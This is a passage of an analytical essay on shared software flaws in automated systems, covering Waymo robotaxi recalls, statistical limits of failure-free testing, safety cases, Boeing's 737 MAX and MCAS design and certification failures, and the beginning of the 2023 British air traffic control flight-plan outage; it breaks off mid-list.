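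### School buses, dark traffic lights and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car passed close to children getting off on one side of the bus, then went past the stop arm on the other. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

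Waymo's engineers traced the fault to an interaction between two features of the program. One was a long-standing rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The other predicted what other road users intended to do, and a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it made those predictions. After the change, a taxi waiting behind a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. The engineers' account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the regulator of a defect.

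A human driver would have understood that a bus letting children off is not waiting to get past anyone. The rules about blocking buses and stopping for them were both reasonable, but the designers had not ensured that the stopping rule would take priority whenever the two conflicted. This omission affected the whole fleet because every taxi received the same software release. The recall form lists 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. The estimate can be much lower in a recall for a badly made part.

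The repair began on 5 November 2025, 44 days after the first incident that Waymo knows of, and finished on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It decided on a formal recall in December, after its safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

The incidents continued. The Austin school district had documented 19 of them, and its lawyer complained that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave reassurances about its software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the repair, but that does not explain two incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo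 vehicles. It found that most of the incidents it had counted happened after the repair (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the later incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones.

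On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut off power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Too many Waymo taxis needed help at once. Taxis stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion, until the company suspended the service.

Waymo said a few days later that its program treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But in some cases the program first sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when the fleet was small. With lights out all over the city, the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

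Suppose, for illustration, that 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute. If ten requests arrive in a minute, no car has to wait. If 400 arrive together, the last car waits ten minutes, very possibly in the middle of a junction. Each request for help was sensible, and the requests would have caused no trouble if only one junction had lost power. A human driver would have noticed the dark shop windows, realised that the whole district had lost power, and taken turns with the other drivers. British air traffic control faced a similar shortage in 2023, when staff had to process flight plans by hand, because it too had only enough staff for the usual number of exceptions.

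A different omission came to light on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its program detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, and again all of them had the defect.

Slowing down is a good response to most uncertain hazards because it gives the driver more time and makes any impact gentler. It is the wrong response to deep water, where the danger comes from the depth and the current. A person who cannot see the bottom would normally stop or turn round. Unlike in the school-bus case, Waymo acted within hours of the incident, barring its whole fleet that day from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. A central change like this can protect every taxi at once, just as it can spread a mistake to all of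 them. The restriction was a stopgap, and in May Waymo was still working on a permanent repair.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo taxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more such incidents followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The company restricted freeway driving again.

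NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to two faults. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so it could treat the empty lane behind the cones as an escape route. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software so that the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when they might be in one. It began installing the repair on 16 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

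Less than four months after service resumed, Waymo's taxis were again involved in incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to be the ones that alarmed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), when three taxis entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits 9 November.

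Within about a day, another Waymo tried to overtake police officers on Interstate 280. They were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic while someone clears the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break, soon after he moved to California. He still slowed down and stayed behind the police, because he could tell from the swerving and flashing lights that he was not supposed to pass.

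Drivers understand closed lanes in much the same way. They know that a lane is empty because people are working in it, and that a gap between two cones is not an entrance. People sometimes drive into roadworks, usually because they are drunk or not looking. Seven sober, attentive drivers in one region would be very unlikely to do so on the same day, but seven Waymos did because the same program was driving all of them.

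The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents had followed the spring's restrictions and repairs. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo uses the same software everywhere, and it stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets too. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

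Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerned the closed lanes. Waymo had no repair ready, so it temporarily kept the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The taxi had obeyed the officer, then something hid the officer from view. A person would have assumed that the officer was still there and the last signal still applied. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

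Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and none from the school-bus fault that it repaired in 2025. The company's figures imply 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, so automation is well ahead on harm so far. Whether it also has a lower expected loss depends on how bad a joint failure could be, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sites. A shared flaw would cancel the gain if it caused 55 additional serious crashes over the same distance, or about one for every 80 cars in the fleet of 4,488.

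Such a disaster is less likely because Waymo releases software in stages and can withdraw the fleet from a type of road within a day. The cars can also still detect and avoid people while breaking a rule, as the company noted about the school buses. However, the cars drove with the school-bus fault for 44 days before the repair began. That would have been far too long if the faulty rule had concerned braking for pedestrians, though a fault that injured people would probably have been discovered sooner.

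### What failure-free driving can prove

The standard rule of thumb for trials without a failure, often called the rule of three, has a short derivation. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash, whatever happened on other miles. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

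(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in twenty.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no worse, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 test cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same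 100 cars.

They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling rides. Waymo has since covered roughly that distance by carrying passengers. At two million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million miles within two weeks of the end of June 2026.

But Waymo taxis had been in at least two fatal crashes by then. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. Waymo counted about three crashes with serious injury or death, which suggests that no more than three were fatal, excluding crashes on freeways and any for which the company could not obtain the police report.

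The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one fatal crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give an observed rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles and an upper limit of about 2.3, roughly twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. These numbers are compatible with the taxis being either much safer than human drivers or twice as deadly, and Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

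Other people seem to have caused both crashes. Without these crashes, the limit would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate, but a fair comparison would also have to remove from the human rate the deaths of people whose own driver did nothing to cause the collision.

The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same system, but the software changes. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the release with the school-bus fault, so those miles could not have revealed that fault. The release was in general use from mid-September until early November, or about 14 million miles at two million a week. Driving that far without a fatal crash would rule out only fatal crash rates above one in 4.7 million miles, nearly 20 times the human rate.

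Waymo pools data from all its software releases. It argues that dividing the data would leave too little for reliable statistics, and that researchers also pool data when they study automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but it does not show that next month's software will be as good as last month's.

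Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million miles on city streets. It excludes freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow, so it provides little evidence about how safely the taxis would drive on freeways or in snow. Mistakes on a freeway happen at higher speed and may involve construction crews standing in the road.

Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring many of these failures. Suppose a taxi encounters a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles. In a million miles it would have only 100 such encounters, and by the rule of three, handling all 100 without fault would rule out only a failure rate above 3%. There are even fewer trials for failures that involve the whole fleet, because an event like the San Francisco power cut counts as one trial, however many taxis were on the road that day.

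### Safety cases and their limits

Engineers had already worked out how little testing can prove about very rare failures, using aircraft computers and nuclear plants as examples. One such analysis is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published in 1993. A flight-control system is typically required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years, and they would have to receive realistic and varied inputs.

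Butler and Finelli also considered whether a manufacturer could avoid this by combining several programs that different teams had written. That works only if the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption to the required accuracy takes as long as testing the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already published evidence against the assumption in 1986. They ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

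Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

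If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. On this evidence alone, a system that has run for ten years without a failure has an even chance of running another ten without one. Establishing even odds of a billion hours without a failure requires observing a billion failure-free hours first. The same arithmetic applies to estimating the rare behaviour of language models from a limited number of trials.

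Taxis have to meet a much easier standard than aircraft. The death rate for human driving on American roads is about one per three million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph, which is some 300 times the aviation limit. Ordinary driving can therefore measure Waymo's average fatality rate within years or decades, if the software does not change too much. The tolerable rate for a fault that makes thousands of cars do something dangerous together is much closer to the aviation standard, so ordinary driving cannot establish how often such a fault will occur.

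The usual reply is that manufacturers don't have to rely on testing alone. In aviation, railways and nuclear power, they prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists the hazards, states the acceptable risk for each, and combines tests with design analysis, simulation and experience from similar systems. Waymo says that it judges every new software release against such criteria before putting it on the road. Simulation can provide some of the evidence without years of driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

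Such evidence can shorten the testing considerably. Suppose an assessor studies the design and concludes that there is a 90% chance it has no dangerous flaw and a 10% chance it has one that kills someone every 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 4%, and after 275 million miles it is below 1%. An assessor who had started at 50% would still put it at 27% after the first 100 million miles. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the design evidence justified the first assessor's 90% confidence.

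Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify enough confidence of this kind for the most demanding requirements. They accepted that careful development, mathematical proof and experience with earlier products all add some confidence, but saw no way to turn them into a figure such as one failure in a billion hours. They therefore warned against building systems that need such a figure to be acceptable. A list of hazards is also limited to what somebody thought of. If the designers did not foresee that two rules would conflict at a school bus, the people writing the safety case may well miss it too, and the simulations will not include it.

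Regulators are nevertheless giving safety cases more importance. California's draft rules required manufacturers to submit safety cases for review, with outside experts helping the reviewers if necessary (Transport Topics, *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). The state adopted its new regulations in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

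Waymo's recalls are some evidence that this kind of assessment can miss problems in practice. The company validated its school-bus repair before installing it, but most of the incidents that NHTSA counted came afterwards. It relied on another repair when it returned to the freeways in June, and by October its taxis were driving into closed lanes again. In both cases the engineers already knew the hazard, which should have made their task easier than finding one that nobody has imagined. The response to the flood was more reassuring, because keeping the cars away from such roads did not require knowing exactly what the program would do in deep water.

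## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing prepared formal safety assessments for the 737 MAX, a single-aisle passenger jet, as aircraft makers have had to do for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

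*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how Boeing came to build MCAS. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in a prosecutorial tone, but they had some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and other official reviewers reached similar conclusions about the main failures.

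### Larger engines and cheaper training

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The 737 sat low because it was designed in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage in by hand. The old engines already hung only 17 inches above the ground, so the new ones did not fit in the same place, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

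The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already too high. In one test manoeuvre, a tightening turn at high speed, pilots also felt less resistance as they pulled back the control column. FAA rules require the resistance to change smoothly, since a sudden drop can lead the pilot to pull too far. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated too high an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

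Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades such "differences training" from level A, which may involve only reading, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing made level B, typically a computer course, a design objective. In December 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA demanded simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The FAA eventually approved a course that took about two hours.

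The training target influenced what Boeing left out of the MAX. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the plane's speed as a check on the ordinary instruments. Boeing already had one on its 787. According to the House committee, managers rejected the proposal because of the cost and because the indicator might have led to simulator training.

That same year, employees discussed how to describe MCAS, worried that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An entry in Boeing's tracking database included the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The employees agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. Boeing replied to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about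 MCAS by name and had called it new. Both accounts may be true. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had received its information in fragments, through groups that were not in contact, which made it hard for anyone to see what MCAS could do.

### One sensor and four seconds

MCAS originally activated only in fast, unusual manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Because a slow aircraft does not produce a high g-force, Boeing also removed that condition, which meant that a wrong angle-of-attack reading was enough to activate MCAS.

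Every MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop MCAS permanently, the crew had to cut electric power to the stabiliser with two other switches.

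Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, had less power over the nose and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. The pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing's own staff had also asked the right questions. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were wrong, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. After a test flight in which MCAS had repeatedly worked against the pilot, someone asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that pilots who fought the software could "find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position.

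Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after raising the limit to 2.5 degrees. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

The design's safety therefore depended on the pilots. FAA guidance assumed that they would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required it to tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

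Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers had approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

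An alert meant to tell the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to correct it, and kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines.

Boeing's internal emails are strong evidence that the company could reasonably have foreseen the problem, contrary to the judgement of Prokop's team. People at Boeing had noticed the single sensor, the repeated activations and the slow reaction, but apparently nobody considered all three together.

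### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told them to switch off the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or that they had switched off its power.

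The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it with the trim switches for several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Indonesian investigators found several causes, which Euronews (2019) summarised as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the final report listed nine contributing factors. A correctly calibrated sensor or a fuller log entry might have prevented the crash, but airlines often fit bad parts and pilots often write incomplete notes, and a design that lets such ordinary mistakes cause a crash is a bad one.

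Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The aircraft had no known technical problems, but its left sensor failed soon after take-off and MCAS activated. By then Boeing and the FAA had reminded pilots about the cutout switches, and this crew used them. The switches cut power to the stabiliser's motor, so the pilots had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

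Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in this crash. The Ethiopian authorities blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022 and attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault. The NTSB agreed about MCAS, but thought a bird had probably hit the sensor and that how the crew managed the aircraft's speed deserved more attention. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that manufacturers should first build aircraft without "inadvertent traps".

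### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, which they put at 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019.

The FAA's estimate implied little danger in the short run. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 310 aircraft were in service on average during the 132 days between the two crashes, or roughly 112 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in that period was a little over 1%.

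The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate also assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to react properly. Of the three crews known to have faced an unwanted MCAS activation in service, two crashed and the third had an extra pilot to help. If the assumption had been right, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would have been about 1 in 3,000. Other crews may have coped without reporting it, but a great many would have had to do so for the assumption to be plausible. Expected crashes rise in proportion to the failure rate, so the FAA would have predicted 150 crashes if it had assumed that one crew in ten would fail.

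China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the jets since the first crash.

### When automation pays the firm

The economic pressure in this case can be written as an inequality. Let *S* be the amount that a firm saves through an automated design, *p* the chance that the design causes a disaster, *L* the total loss to everyone if it does, and *b* the share of that loss that the firm itself will bear. A firm that considers only its own interest chooses the design when

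*S* > *b* · *p* · *L*.

If *b* is below 1, the firm may accept a risk that is too high for society as a whole. The break-even probability, *S* / (*b* · *L*), is the highest chance of disaster at which the choice still pays.

For Boeing, one part of *S* is known. The company avoided giving Southwest a discount of up to $391 million by avoiding simulator training. Its direct costs from the crashes and the grounding were about $20 billion by the end of 2020. The break-even probability was therefore about 2%, assuming that a design with proper training would have prevented the disaster. The table shows this probability under other assumptions, the last three of which are invented.

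| What the firm expects to lose in a disaster | Saving | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, as Boeing did | $391 million | 2.0% |
| $20 billion, plus $10 million for each of the 346 deaths | $391 million | 1.7% |
| $10 billion, because insurers pay the other half | $391 million | 3.9% |
| $1 billion, for lawsuits and a repair but no grounding | $391 million | 39% |
| $20 billion, but simulator training would also lose it a large order | $2.6 billion | 13% |

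The last row shows the effect of competition. In 2011 Lion Air ordered 230 Boeing 737s, most of them MAXs, for $22 billion. If a manufacturer expects a 10% profit on such an order and fears that requiring extra training would send the customer to Airbus, the requirement puts another $2.2 billion in profit at risk.

Insurance and liability limits reduce *b*. An insurer can charge more for a dangerous design only if it knows about the danger, and even the FAA did not fully understand MCAS. Indonesian law limited an airline's liability for a death on a domestic flight to about $80,000, or roughly $15 million for everyone on flight 610. An airline that considered only this sum would have had little reason to pay for extra training. American courts apply no such limit to manufacturers, but a company cannot pay out more than it has, so if a disaster costs ten times what the company is worth, the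 company bears at most a tenth of the loss.

Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes undue risks because another party will bear the consequences. In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a paper they describe as speculative, NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner apply the idea to AI systems whose decisions people generally cannot interrupt. They argue that an owner who introduces such a system without accepting full responsibility for it shifts the risk onto others. They suggest countering this with liability and regulation, and cite insurance deductibles, which leave customers with part of each loss.

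Moral hazard between Boeing and the public explains less of this case than one might expect, because Boeing bore most of the measurable cost. Adding the full value of the lives lost only lowers the break-even probability from 2.0% to 1.7%. The FAA's estimate implied that at least one more crash was almost certain over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the software. With *p* close to 1, Boeing's expected loss was about 50 times the saving from Southwest, so the decision was a very bad one even on financial grounds alone.

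Optimism is a better explanation. Boeing's engineers judged one dangerous combination of sensor failures so improbable that they did not test it in the simulator, and they assumed that pilots would deal with the rest. There was also some moral hazard inside the company. The chief project engineer received restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 as a reward for keeping to the schedule. He and the general manager had both approved the stronger MCAS, and both had moved to other posts before the first crash. Employees in their position are rewarded within months for meeting a deadline, while a disaster may come years later and mostly harm other people.

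### Penalties for unsafe firms and the record of air travel

Those who trust the market and the regulators can point to the consequences Boeing faced. The company lost billions of dollars and its best-selling jet was grounded (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The board dismissed the chief executive in December 2019. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The Justice Department later found that Boeing had broken this agreement but reached another with the company, worth about $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

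Penalties on this scale should make other manufacturers more careful, but only if they think a disaster is possible. Boeing had just as much to lose in 2016 and was not deterred. Airlines also have little choice of supplier, since Airbus is the only other large maker of such jets and its waiting list is years long.

Regulation was weak before the crashes. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose own employees checked the work on the regulator's behalf. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure". Regulation worked much better after the second crash, when a worldwide grounding prevented MCAS from killing anyone else. The United States kept the grounding in force for 20 months.

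The strongest evidence in favour of automation is aviation's long-run safety record. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. At roughly four billion boardings a year, the earliest rate would mean about 11,400 deaths annually and the latest about 290.

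Automation is responsible for part of the improvement. Aircraft now warn pilots before they fly into a mountain and give them instructions for avoiding other aircraft, and many prevent a pilot from pulling the nose up into a stall. Engines, weather forecasts and training have also improved, and investigators have studied each crash so that others could learn from it. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these changes. But even if automation accounts for only a tenth of the improvement, it saves over 1,100 lives a year at present traffic, more than three times the number who died in the two MAX crashes.

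Automation has therefore probably reduced both the average error rate and the expected loss in aviation as a whole, but a particular program can still be much more dangerous than the average. The MAX had two fatal crashes in around half a million flights, many times the rate of other modern jets, while the worldwide average went on improving. All the aircraft had the same flaw, but each needed its own sensor fault to trigger it. This limited the damage in a way that would not apply to every automated system, because the crashes happened one at a time and regulators could ground the remaining aircraft.

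### The redesign and the new certification rules

Boeing described its new version of MCAS when Indonesia published its report in October 2019. The software now acts only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a wrong reading. Pilots can always overpower it with the control column. If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches itself off. The new version is much more like the one on the tanker.

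The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. Airlines first had to install the new software, separate some of the wiring to the tail, test the sensors on every aircraft and make sure the alert for disagreeing sensors worked. Every pilot also had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried for years to avoid before recommending it in January 2020.

Comparing two sensors does not protect against a common-cause failure that makes both give similar wrong readings. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus froze in similar positions over Spain. The computers used the readings from the two that agreed and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

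Congress changed the certification process in December 2020, and the new provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate approval of a new critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf.

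In August 2024 the FAA also revised its general rules for safety assessments, setting stricter limits on hidden faults that could become catastrophic when combined with one other failure. The agency had inspected and certified every new MAX itself since 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing do so again in alternate weeks.

Cost still affects what goes into the cockpit. Newer airliners have a central alerting system that helps pilots prioritize warnings. The FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. The 2020 law required such a system on any model certified after December 2022, but Congress then exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval. In return, Boeing has to equip the whole MAX fleet with a further, computed check on the angle of attack. The idea is similar to the synthetic airspeed indicator that Boeing's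 managers rejected in 2013.

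## The British air traffic control failure of 2023

Britain's automatic processing of flight plans stopped on 28 August 2023 because the software could not handle a flight plan that complied fully with international rules. No equipment had failed, whereas each MAX crash began with a faulty sensor, so the British failure is a purer case of a design omission.

The flight plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, due to leave at about 4 a.m. British time. The British system receives each plan four hours before the aircraft is due to enter British airspace. This one arrived at 8:32 a.m. on a bank holiday Monday, one of the busiest days of the year. The aircraft was then over northern Canada, according to the plan's timetable.

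### How the software read the route

A flight plan describes a route mainly as a series of waypoints, which are named positions. The British software received two descriptions of this route. One was the airline's own text, which can name an airway (a fixed air route) without listing every waypoint along it. The other was a fuller list from EUROCONTROL, whose computers had added the missing waypoints. Near the end, the airline had written only that the aircraft would follow airway UN859 from GWC (Goodwood, in Sussex) to LGL (L'Aigle, in Normandy). EUROCONTROL's list included the waypoints in between, one of which was DVL (Deauville).

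DVL also stands for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which was on the route too. The Civil Aviation Authority quotes an estimate that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another. International standards keep such duplicates far apart so that people do not confuse them. These two are about 4,000 nautical miles apart, but a program that compares only the letters can still confuse them.

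| Description | Waypoints in order (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Airline's text | DIK, **DVL** (Devil's Lake), VBI … KESIX, APSOV, SOSIM … KIDLI, GWC, LGL, BOBSA |
| EUROCONTROL's list | DIK, **DVL** (Devil's Lake), VBI … KESIX, APSOV, SOSIM … GWC … SITET, ETRAT, **DVL** (Deauville), LGL, BOBSA |

The software had to cut out the British part of the route and send it to the controllers' system. NATS later reconstructed what it did:

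1. It looked through EUROCONTROL's list for the point where the route entered British airspace, and found APSOV.
2. It looked through the same list for the exit point, and found SITET.
3. It searched the airline's text from the beginning for APSOV, and found it.
4. It searched the airline's text from the end backwards for SITET. The airline had not listed SITET, and did not have to. The designers had provided for this.
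5. It took the next waypoint after SITET in EUROCONTROL's list, ETRAT, and searched for that instead. ETRAT was missing from the airline's text as well.
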